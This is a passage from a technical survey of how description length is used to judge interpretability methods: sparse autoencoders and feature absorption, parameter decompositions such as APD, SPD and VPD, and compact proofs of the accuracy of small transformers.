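Splitting lowers L0 but lengthens the message if A and B are independent, and it shortens the message a great deal if they nearly always occur together. Splitting begins to shorten the message when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of about 0.16. Minimizing description length therefore justifies a combined feature only when the combination is common enough, whereas minimizing L0 can justify one even when the combination is rarer.

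Both SAEs carry the same information, so a sender who coded all the features jointly would need the same number of bits for either (0.595 in the last row). The differences in the table come entirely from coding each feature separately, which wastes bits whenever one feature helps to predict another. Minimising the sum of separate entropies therefore amounts to looking for features that are as statistically independent as possible. The number of bits doesn't show whether the network uses those features.

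### Hierarchies and absorption

Many concepts are nested. Every bird is an animal, so a feature for "bird" should never be active without the feature for "animal". But SAEs are trained for sparsity, and an SAE can reduce the number of active features by turning "animal" off whenever "bird" is on. The "animal" feature then covers all animals except birds. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it misleads anyone who trusts the label "animal" and expects the feature to detect every animal.

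Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. The absorbed version, with features for "bird" and "other animal", has an L0 of 0.10, against 0.15 for the version in which "animal" and "bird" are both active for birds. The absorbed version also has a shorter plain description length. Coding its two features separately takes 0.573 bits per input, against 0.755 for the other version.

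Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this with a hierarchical code. The sender first says whether "animal" is active, and reports on "bird" only if it is. With p_A for the probability of an animal and p_(B|A) for the probability that an animal is a bird, the length is

H(p_A) + p_A · H(p_(B|A)),

which comes to 0.469 + 0.1 = 0.569 bits. Each tree of features still makes sense without the others, so the code respects independent additivity. But the SAE needs the hierarchy built into its encoder and decoder, otherwise nobody knows which features depend on which. The advantage over the absorbed version is also tiny here, at 0.004 bits, so in practice other differences between SAEs could easily outweigh it. Matryoshka SAEs tackle the problem during training instead, with nested dictionaries in which the first features must reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones.

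### Sparsity as a stand-in for length

Much recent work still treats sparsity as the length of the message. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the absolute feature activations, which depends on an arbitrary scale because doubling the length of the decoder's directions and halving the activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 and assume that the receiver already has the decoder.

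Their question is whether a sparse and accurate SAE will have features with a single meaning each. They assume that the activations come from a known list of concepts, each with its own direction, and define the polysemanticity of m features as

P = (1/m) Σ_i (1 − max_ℓ cos²(v_i, c_ℓ)),

where c_ℓ is the direction of concept ℓ. P is zero if every feature lines up with one concept. They prove that an upper limit on P can never improve the best combination of L0 and error, and usually makes it worse if concepts often occur together. In a simplified model where every feature matches one concept, L0 and squared error add up to a constant, the average number of concepts present. Dropping a concept that occurs on 20% of inputs lowers the first by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. An SAE that mixes concepts can do better than that.

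Counting bits instead of active features would only partly solve this. In the example with A and B, the two-feature SAE has P = 0. If the directions are perpendicular and equally long, the three-feature SAE has P = 1/6, because its "both" feature lies halfway between two concepts. The three-feature SAE has the lower L0 in every row of the table, but the shorter description only in the last two, where A and B are more strongly correlated. Choosing it in those cases may not be a mistake. By this definition, a feature for "New York" is a mixture of "new" and "York", and few people would want to lose it.

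Nobody has the list of true concepts for real networks, so Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any substitute for P should satisfy, and checked existing measures against them on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used measure clearly passed. Automated interpretation, in which a language model writes and tests labels for features, did worse than much simpler measures. The lack of a measure that clearly passes makes MDL harder to test, since a test needs an independent way to tell which SAE has the better features.

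### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE also assumes that every concept is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry about this assumption. It models an activation as one stable component plus variation spread over many directions. The variation may be large in total, but it is small in each direction, so sparsity suppresses it.

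*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on and off together, and uses description length to choose the block size. The message has four parts: which k of the G blocks are active, the values inside them, the remaining error down to a fixed tolerance, and the dictionary, whose length is divided by the number of tokens it is used to encode. The message therefore includes both the dictionary and the excess error, which the GPT-2 calculation left out.

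Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to identify which ones are active. With 32,768 directions and 32 of them active, identifying the active ones takes 362 bits. If the directions are grouped into 8,192 blocks of four and 8 blocks are active, identifying the active blocks takes 89 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error to correct, but they require sending more values.

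Fel and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a vision model. To set the tolerance, they made its activations coarser until performance on other tasks suffered. Image classification and segmentation hardly changed until the coarser activations explained less than about 80% of the variance, while depth estimation required about 90%. Setting the tolerance this way is better founded than choosing a round number, although the result depends on the task. At the 80% level, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used about three on average.

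Some of their other results suggest that the shorter descriptions are also better. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, SAEs divide curves among many features, each for a narrow range of orientations. A single block covered all the orientations and represented the angle by the position within the block, so the SAE, rather than the network, seems to have introduced the feature splitting. On DINOv3, the best single block identified image classes more accurately than the best single SAE feature at every sparsity tested. But the researchers did not check whether the SAE or block size with the shortest message was the best at such tasks, which a test of MDL as a selection rule would require.

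Selection by description length has been tried on digits, synthetic vectors and a vision model, but apparently not on a language model. The GPT-2 calculation gives the description length of a single SAE and does not choose among several. A proper test would be to train SAEs of many widths to the same loss, pick the one with the shortest description length, and check whether its features predict the effects of interventions better than the other SAEs' features do.

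One SAE might do better on such a test at a loose tolerance and another at a strict one. When another reader of the original proposal asked about this possibility, one of the researchers said they expected it, at least if every feature uses the same precision, but they had not tested it rigorously.

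## Description length applied to a network's weights

An SAE describes a network's activations as a list of features, but does not show how the weights turn one layer's features into the next layer's. Researchers have therefore also tried to split the weights into parts, using description length to decide where to split.

### Components that add up to the network

All the weights of a network, listed in order, form one long vector θ. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, and a decomposition is a set of components P_1, …, P_C that add up to θ. A component can have nonzero entries in any number of neurons, attention heads and layers, so it does not have to follow those divisions.

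Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one direction in weight space. Changing the weights along that direction should alter the output on inputs that need the fact, but not on any others.

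"Interpretability in Parameter Space" proposes splitting a network's weights into components with three properties. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them on any one input, and each should be simple. The paper calls the first property faithfulness, although it concerns the weights and not the network's behaviour.

They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector u and a row vector v. Its output is u scaled by the dot product of v and the input. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but if it has rank one, the two vectors describe it in 1,536 numbers. A matrix of rank r takes r such pairs, so for low-rank matrices, description length is roughly proportional to rank. For a 768 × 768 matrix above rank 384, listing the pairs takes more numbers than listing the entries.

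### Counting the bits for one input

Braun and colleagues derive their method from the number of bits needed to describe which parts of a network matter on one input. Suppose every component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. Each has an attribution, a number that estimates how much the output depends on it, and sending one attribution takes α bits. As with SAE features, the sender transmits only the nonzero attributions and uses log₂ C bits to identify which of the C components each one belongs to.

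Some mechanisms need more than one rank-one piece. Two pieces that the network always uses together take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components, but only log₂ C + 2α bits as a single component of rank two, because one name serves for both. For components of any rank, the description length for input x is

L(x) = Σ_{c active on x} (log₂ C + α · rank(P_c)),

where rank(P_c) is the sum of the ranks of the component's matrices in all layers.

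Merging components leaves fewer to name, but if an input needs only half of a merged component, its description must include the other half too. The value of α determines how often two pieces must occur together before merging them shortens the description. At a very high α, every component stays at rank one. At α = 0, all of them merge into the whole network, whose name takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Naming the edges of a circuit led to the same absurd result, and the remedy was to add c bits for each edge's function. Here, α · rank replaces those c bits.

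L(x) measures how much of the network a person has to examine to account for one output. It is not part of the total L(E) + L(B|E), because a receiver who has all the components can add them up and run the network on any input without being told which ones matter. A decomposition can make L(x) much smaller without shortening the description of the network as a whole.

### Three losses and three toy models

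A training algorithm cannot minimise L(x) directly, because the number of active components and their ranks change in jumps and provide no gradient. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the method that Braun and colleagues introduced, uses three losses in its place:

- The **faithfulness loss** is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- The **minimality loss** is the difference between the network's output and the output of the k components with the highest attributions, run on their own. APD estimates the attributions from gradients.
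- The **simplicity loss** adds up |λ|^p over the singular values λ of the active components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The sum in the simplicity loss, a power of the Schatten norm, approximates the rank when p is small. At p = 0.5, the sum is 2 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 1, but 1.19 for a rank-one matrix with the same sum of squared singular values. However, scaling a matrix down also lowers the sum without changing the rank.

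Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The first compresses a few active input features into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, then reconstructs them. Its mechanisms should be the columns of its weight matrix, one per feature. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best-matching component was 0.998 with five features in two dimensions, and 0.996 with 40 features in ten dimensions. The components were only 89% and 94% of the correct length, respectively, which Braun and colleagues suspect is partly due to the simplicity loss. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition could not have found these components, because they return at most two parts for a matrix of rank two.

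The second network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It has only 50 neurons, so each neuron contributes to the functions for several inputs. APD found a component for every function. When the researchers ablated half of the components at random but kept those for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. When they ablated the relevant components as well, the error rose sharply. Some components also contained part of a second function.

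The third network divides the 50 neurons between two layers. APD found components that span both layers, though more of them mixed two functions.

APD is computationally demanding because each component has as many entries as the network has parameters. It also required extensive tuning, and in the five-feature case it worked only after a change in how it computed attributions.

### From attributions to random ablation

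The minimality loss has a more basic weakness, which Braun and colleagues illustrate with a construction. They start with C specialised networks that are unrelated to the original, each able to handle some of its inputs. They subtract the sum of these networks' weights from θ and add 1/C of the difference to each network. The resulting components sum exactly to θ, and if C is large, a single component is enough for any input. L(x) can therefore be very short even though the components don't explain how the original network works.

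One can exclude such cases by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of inactive components is partly or completely switched off. The unrelated specialists fail this test because they interfere with each other when several run at once. APD's losses did not enforce this requirement, but the researchers checked it afterwards by random ablation.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built the test into training. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory than full components. It also replaces gradient attributions, which are often inaccurate, and the fixed number k, which researchers would not know in advance for a real network. Small auxiliary networks instead predict the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the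 subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

with r drawn at random between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always runs at full strength, and one with g = 0 can have any strength. Training keeps the output close to the original network's while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. Only the subcomponents that the network cannot do without should keep a high g.

On the first toy network, SPD recovered the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the correct ones. It also succeeded on two networks where APD had failed. One was a version of the first toy network with an extra matrix in the middle that copies its input unchanged. The other divided the functions among three layers.

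APD and SPD disagreed on the second toy network. APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, in effect a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's answer was wrong because k was badly chosen. They also acknowledge that they weren't sure beforehand what the right answer was for this matrix, so SPD's result doesn't count as recovering a known mechanism.

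SPD's answer also depends on a setting. If the penalty on g was too weak, several subcomponents of the input matrix became active for the same function, and if it was too strong, the rank-50 component broke up into roughly one piece per function. In a toy network the researcher can see when this happens. (The group later found that a change to the importance function largely prevented the break-up.)

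Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried SPD on transformers. They worked independently of the group that developed it but often discussed the method with them. Their first network had two attention layers, and its task was to find an earlier occurrence of a marker and repeat the token that followed it. SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit, with one subcomponent in each of five matrices and eleven in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of the copied token. The output matched the original network's almost perfectly, but the attention pattern in the first layer did not, perhaps because most positions in that layer have no effect on the answer.

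Christensen and Smith also used SPD to decompose GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. For each athlete, removing one or two of these from the first MLP greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport. This shows that SPD can locate weights that matter for a fact, but it is a weak test of description length. The two answers take only about 31 bits to state, so 96 pieces of the network cannot be the shortest description of that behaviour. Christensen and Smith also warn that with so little data, training can write a new computation into unused subcomponents instead of finding the one already in the network. They added a loss to discourage this, and describe their evaluation as qualitative and task-specific.

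### Searching for the worst ablation

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced a third method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), and applied it to a whole language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many parameters as GPT-2 small. VPD decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain 28 million of the parameters, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back.

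Random ablation is too weak a test for a model of this size, because a random draw from tens of thousands of subcomponents is unlikely to select the few combinations that do serious damage when ablated. Decompositions trained with random ablation alone could look accurate on average, but a deliberate search found ablations that made the output worse than random.

VPD therefore adds an optimiser that adjusts r to make the output as different from the original as possible. The optimiser can only weaken subcomponents with an importance below one. Training then changes the subcomponents and their importances to resist these ablations. For example, if two subcomponents cancel each other out, the optimiser could change the output by removing just one, so VPD has to mark both as important.

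The subcomponents don't have to add up exactly to the original weights, because VPD keeps the remainder of each matrix as an extra part. This part always has an importance of zero, so the optimiser can weaken it too. The full objective has five terms: one for adversarial ablation, one for random ablation, one for the size of the remainder and two for minimality. One minimality term penalises importance, and the other, the frequency-minimality loss, penalises subcomponents that are important too often.

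### Why frequent subcomponents take more bits

The frequency-minimality loss is included because a rank-one subcomponent can still perform more than one function. Suppose one subcomponent contains two unrelated circuits that the network uses on different inputs. Splitting it in two wouldn't reduce the number of active subcomponents on any input, so it wouldn't lower the penalty on importance.

If s_c is the number of tokens in a batch on which subcomponent c is important, the extra loss is roughly proportional to

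Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c).

A subcomponent that is important on 2,000 of the 32,768 tokens in a training batch contributes about 21,900 to the sum, whereas two subcomponents that are each important on 1,000 tokens contribute 19,900 together. Both versions contribute 2,000 to the importance penalty. At the paper's weights, splitting the subcomponent in two lowers the combined penalty by about 8%.

The information-theoretic argument for the logarithm concerns rounding. If the sender gives each number in a subcomponent to b bits of precision, the rounding error is proportional to 2^(−b). Assume that an error of size δ has no effect where the subcomponent is unimportant and adds a KL divergence of about a·δ^n wherever it is important. The total damage is then proportional to s_c · 2^(−nb), and to keep it below a fixed limit, the sender needs

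b > (1/n) log₂ s_c + constant.

With n = 2, each doubling of the frequency adds half a bit per number. If the description of each input includes the weights used on it, these bits appear s_c times, so their total has the form s_c log₂ s_c.

This last step assumes that the sender transmits the weights again for every input. If the receiver gets the dictionary once and keeps it, the extra precision adds bits only once. Two subcomponents then take more bits than one, so the argument would favour leaving them merged. The loss also treats all subcomponents alike, although one in an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers and one in an attention matrix has 1,536. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presents the derivation as a partial motivation and says the researchers chose the loss's form largely by trial and error.

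### What the decomposition of a language model contains

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these had nonzero importance at any one token position. Specifying which 205 takes about 1,440 bits. Those 205 contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, or 1 to 3% of the weights that VPD decomposed. All 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices, so any real shortening is in describing what the network does on a single input.

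These figures don't include the network that predicts the importances. It is a transformer with about 400 million weights in its layers alone, six times as many as the model it helps to explain. Someone who wants to know which subcomponents matter on a new input needs either this network or a list of them from the sender.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when only some of the subcomponents run. The last column gives the point in training when the original model reached the same loss.

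| Subcomponents in use | Loss on text | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after an eighth of its training, so the 205 subcomponents are missing much of what it learned later. The loss also compares the output with real text, but a description of the model has to reproduce the model's own probabilities.

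The adversarial tests do measure the KL divergence from the model. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful ablation, it was 0.83, or 1.2 bits per token if the logarithms are natural, as is usual. It rose to 5.5 bits after 80 steps, 36 after 160 and 58 after 320. An explanation that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would need at most 15.6 bits of correction per token. A long enough search can therefore find ablations of supposedly unimportant parts that make the output a worse match to the model than equal probabilities would be.

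*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete resistance to adversarial ablation is an unreasonable requirement. When a network runs more circuits than it has neurons, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, which normally cancels out. An unrestricted search could remove every inactive circuit whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up. The tests therefore had to use the same ablation for all the sequences in a batch. This makes it hard to exploit the noise on a particular input, so a divergence of 58 bits is still a serious defect, and the researchers expect that much greater robustness is possible.

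The paper suggests requiring only as much robustness as people need for the ablations they want to make, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology. This is a tolerance rule that treats harmful ablations as acceptable errors if nobody is likely to try them. The paper also proposes predicting, for each input, how the error changes as subcomponents drop out. A reader could then choose between short, rough descriptions and long, accurate ones, instead of accepting a fixed cut-off.

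Many language models have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each spread across several heads, produce much of that behaviour. Removing their interaction greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. A circuit made of whole heads, like those discussed earlier, would have to include several heads for this one behaviour, along with everything else those heads do.

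### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternatives to VPD are transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations they are given. A per-layer transcoder predicts one MLP's output, while a cross-layer transcoder's features also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Transcoders replace the MLPs with new functions, whereas VPD's subcomponents are pieces of the original weights.

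When the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD raised the loss on text less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity. This held for three ways of counting sparsity, including the total number of active parameters, which is the closest to a description length. But VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained on the output of each layer.

VPD no longer did better in general when compared with transcoders trained on the final output. The best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2 under the conditions they had trained for, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. They did far worse under other conditions. Per-layer transcoders that had always received the original model's activations during training raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's slightly wrong outputs instead. VPD's results stayed in the same range under all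 conditions.

A short description that works only under its training conditions is weak evidence about the network's mechanism, so the stability matters more than the lost lead. VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. The number of subcomponents it used hardly changed when it started with half or four times as many, while the transcoders used almost every feature they had.

VPD does less well on consistency. Between runs with different random starting points, its best-matching rank-one matrices had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for random matrices. The column vectors alone scored 0.48. Transcoders trained on each layer's output scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type, but those trained on the final output scored no better than VPD. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. That would fit the thousands of valid explanations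 that Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks.

### Grouping subcomponents

A mechanism that spans several matrices needs several subcomponents, so something has to group them into full components. Bushnaq and colleagues had done this by inspection in SPD's toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does it with an explicit MDL formula. For k groups, it minimises

Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α · r_i),

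where s_i is the number of tokens on which at least one member of group i is important, and r_i is the group's total rank. This is L(x) from APD, added up over all the tokens.

The paper justifies the two terms with two kinds of receiver. One receiver gets descriptions for a whole dataset. The sender transmits the dictionary to this receiver once, and then only the names of the active groups. The formula leaves out the length of the dictionary. Each of the other receivers gets the description of a single token and has no dictionary, so the sender has to transmit the weights themselves. The value of α determines how much these other receivers count.

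The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, usually choosing one of the merges that shorten the description most. The choice is partly random, which helps the algorithm avoid dead ends. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the grouping it had when merging stopped shortening the description.

Suppose two subcomponents are important equally often, and q is the probability that one is important when the other is. Merging them shortens the description if

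α < (q / (1 − q)) · (log₂ k) / 2.

With 10,000 groups and α = 1, two groups merge if they occur together more than about 13% of the time. At α = 10, the threshold is 60%. If α were the number of bits in a rank-one part of a 768 × 768 matrix (12,288 at 8 bits per number), the threshold would be 99.95%. The choice of α can therefore determine almost the entire result, and the researchers tested few values. They rarely used the groups in their analysis, because most subcomponents seemed interpretable on their own.

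Another limit is that the formula uses log₂ k bits for each name, however common the group is. The key subcomponent behind the previous-token behaviour is important on 99.8% of tokens, so a code suited to its frequency would need about 0.02 bits per token to report it, compared with 13 under the formula. The algorithm is also limited to subcomponents that are important at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism such as copying, where one part acts at the source and another at the destination.

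### Which description should be short

Each term in VPD's training objective has some connection to description length, but the objective is not measured in bits. At the end of training the total was 24.62, of which the remainder term contributed 24.0. The researchers multiply that term by ten million, and they found that the choice of multiplier did not matter much. Agreement with the original output contributed about 0.41 and minimality 0.22.

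With 205 active subcomponents, the minimality terms come to about 0.001 for each, whereas naming one takes at least 7 bits. One bit of error therefore has, in effect, the same weight in the objective as several thousand bits of names. A sender who had to transmit one sampled token per position would use fewer bits by sending the token, which takes 15.6 bits or less, than by sending a list of 205 subcomponents. Some weighting like this is therefore necessary if the aim is to understand the computation, but the researchers chose the weights by hand, mostly by looking for decompositions that were both sparse and accurate.

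Even an objective measured exactly in bits would not settle what the description should describe. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, sparse dictionaries give short descriptions of activations, and VPD gives short descriptions of the weights that matter on an input. Neither describes the computation itself, which also includes the nonlinear steps between the weight matrices. The paper uses rank and frequency as substitutes for the simplicity of that computation but gives no reason to think they are the best ones. It describes finding a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is as an open problem.

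A matrix can have high rank and still be simple to describe. The copying matrix in the modified toy network just passes its input on unchanged, but it has the highest possible rank. SPD correctly split it into two subcomponents in the two-dimensional case, and a 768-dimensional version would need 768, all of them active on nearly every input. Conversely, a rank-one matrix takes few numbers to write down, but it can feed thousands of neurons and may have a complicated effect on the output.

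Rank also depends on how a network arranges its computation. Braun and colleagues point out that two networks could do essentially the same thing, one in a single layer and the other across several, and the component in the second network could have the higher total rank. A measure of simplicity should give both the same value. They speculate that a version of the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways the weights can change without making the network worse, might do so.

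## Proof length and surprise as measures of an explanation

Description length measures the bits needed to write an explanation down, but not the work needed to use it. A network's weights completely describe what it computes, yet finding out how often it is right may take an enormous amount of computation. Two criteria related to MDL measure how well an explanation supports a specific claim about a network, such as "it is right at least 95% of the time".

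### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed converting an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number b. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher b.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain procedure, applied to any network of the given architecture, returns a number b no higher than that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the procedure on one particular network. The record is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

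The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers. Its bound on accuracy is exact, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, 0% is a valid lower bound for any network and takes no computation. A useful explanation leads to a proof much shorter than brute force, with a bound well above zero.

According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers can use this method to test causal explanations obtained by any other means. A false explanation can't produce a falsely high bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) makes this an explicit requirement. The checking program receives the weights and the explanation, and must return a valid lower bound even if the explanation is wrong.

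This measure counts computation. The checker of a proof, like the receiver of a list of edges, already has the weights, but now most of the expense is the computation needed to run the network. The drawback is that operations and accuracy have different units, so they can't be added into one total to minimise, and the result is a curve that trades simplicity against fidelity. Fidelity here also concerns only correct answers, so a proof that a network is right 95% of the time need not explain what it does in the other 5%.

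### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The explanation is simply that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of the four numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

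The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. The table gives averages for five of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
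| The same, with a cheaper error bound | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column counts the values the proof has to look up because the explanation does not supply them. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ = 16.8 million sequences, or about 1.1 billion numbers.

The cubic proof relies on the network's output being the sum of what the head copies and a small direct contribution from the last number. It checks only sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right on a longer list if it is right on every such sequence built from that list's numbers. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary (64³ is 262,144), however many numbers the network has to compare. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than brute force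 and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points.

Checking every combination of three values would take cubic time, so the sub-cubic proofs use the attention pattern instead. If a number is well below the largest, the head hardly attends to it, so the proof can assume the worst about what the head copies from it and still reach the right answer. The simplified versions also replace the 64 × 64 table of attention scores with a single rank-one matrix and a bound on the remainder. The approximation is good because the table's largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest.

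Across the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. For a fixed type of proof, the bound tended to be tighter in networks that fitted the explanation better. Where this relationship was clearest, how close the attention table was to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. But when Gross and colleagues pooled all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding tended to have looser bounds. The shortest proofs use the most understanding but also discard the most detail, so two explanations can be compared fairly only at equal length or equal tightness.

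The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only examine two variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately allows y to take a different value in each, which can make the result much too low. If g depends mostly on y, one can first move its average over z into f, then minimise only the small remaining variation separately. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees 34.9% instead of 70.2%, with about the same number of operations and unexplained dimensions. A loose bound may therefore come from a poor explanation or from wasteful algebra.

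The saving in computation grows with the size of the task. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. Testing a random sample of sequences would give a better estimate of the accuracy with little effort, but it would not guarantee that accuracy or show why the network succeeds.

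### Errors without structure

The weakest bounds in the table come from the remainder of the attention scores. These scores are the product of four matrices. After the researchers removed the main directions from each matrix, the remainder looked like random noise. In the network they studied most closely, it changed the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. That is small, since raising a number by one changes its score by about 7.

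Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices together, which a short proof can't afford. The cheaper methods bound the matrices separately and assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way:

| Method | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them, bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Use the largest singular value of each | 43 |
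| Compare entries within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Use the overall size (Frobenius norm) of each | 2,732 |

With a bound of 97, the proof cannot rule out that the head attends more to a number than to one that is 13 higher. The network does not do this, but nobody has a short argument that shows it. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors fail to build up across a network's layers. If so, a good explanation could still lead to a useless bound.

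### Addition, permutations and stories

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to networks with an MLP. Their networks add two numbers a and b modulo 59, meaning they output the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as waves and that the MLP doubles the waves' frequency. They had established the doubling by running the MLP on every input, so they had no shorter account of how the MLP worked.

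Yip and colleagues explained the step as numerical integration, in which one estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. For a wave of frequency k and a possible answer c, the neurons together approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron has its own φ, which sets the position of its rectangle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

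This gives a quick way to bound the MLP's error. Apart from a linear part, which is easy to handle exactly, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the curve stays close to each rectangle's height across that rectangle's width. Adding up the possible errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons and covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs at once.

For the four frequencies in the main network, the guaranteed bound on the error was between 48 and 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual error was 3 to 5%. Where rectangles overlap too much, neighbouring gaps partly cancel the error, but Yip and colleagues know of no way to account for this without much computation.

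Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, of which 100 fitted the basic pattern in every neuron. In 82% of the cases they examined in these networks, the actual errors were below 10%. The median bound for those cases was 40%. They count any bound below 100% as informative, but their naive bound is 85%, so halving that figure is better evidence for the explanation than just getting below 100%. These percentages concern the MLP's calculation and do not by themselves guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

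Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for networks of this kind, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound on accuracy from either. Their own explanation, which combines elements of both, gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, it is unclear whether the explanation is wrong or the proof's bound is too loose.

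All these proofs needed a person to write an argument for one particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to avoid that with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE in which one set of features reconstructs the activations of many layers. If ε_l is the largest possible error at layer l, the proof uses

ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + t_l,

where K_l is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and t_l is the new error it introduces. If K_l were 2 in each of ten layers, an early error could grow a thousandfold, so it is not surprising that the method gives no useful bound for a whole language model.

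Part of t_l arises because several features act on the same neuron. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 80% but also increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. The researchers consider this measure of interaction between features, rather than the proof, their main contribution.

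### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) attributes this to the difficulty of proving a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although almost everyone expects it because the digits show no pattern that would favour one over another.

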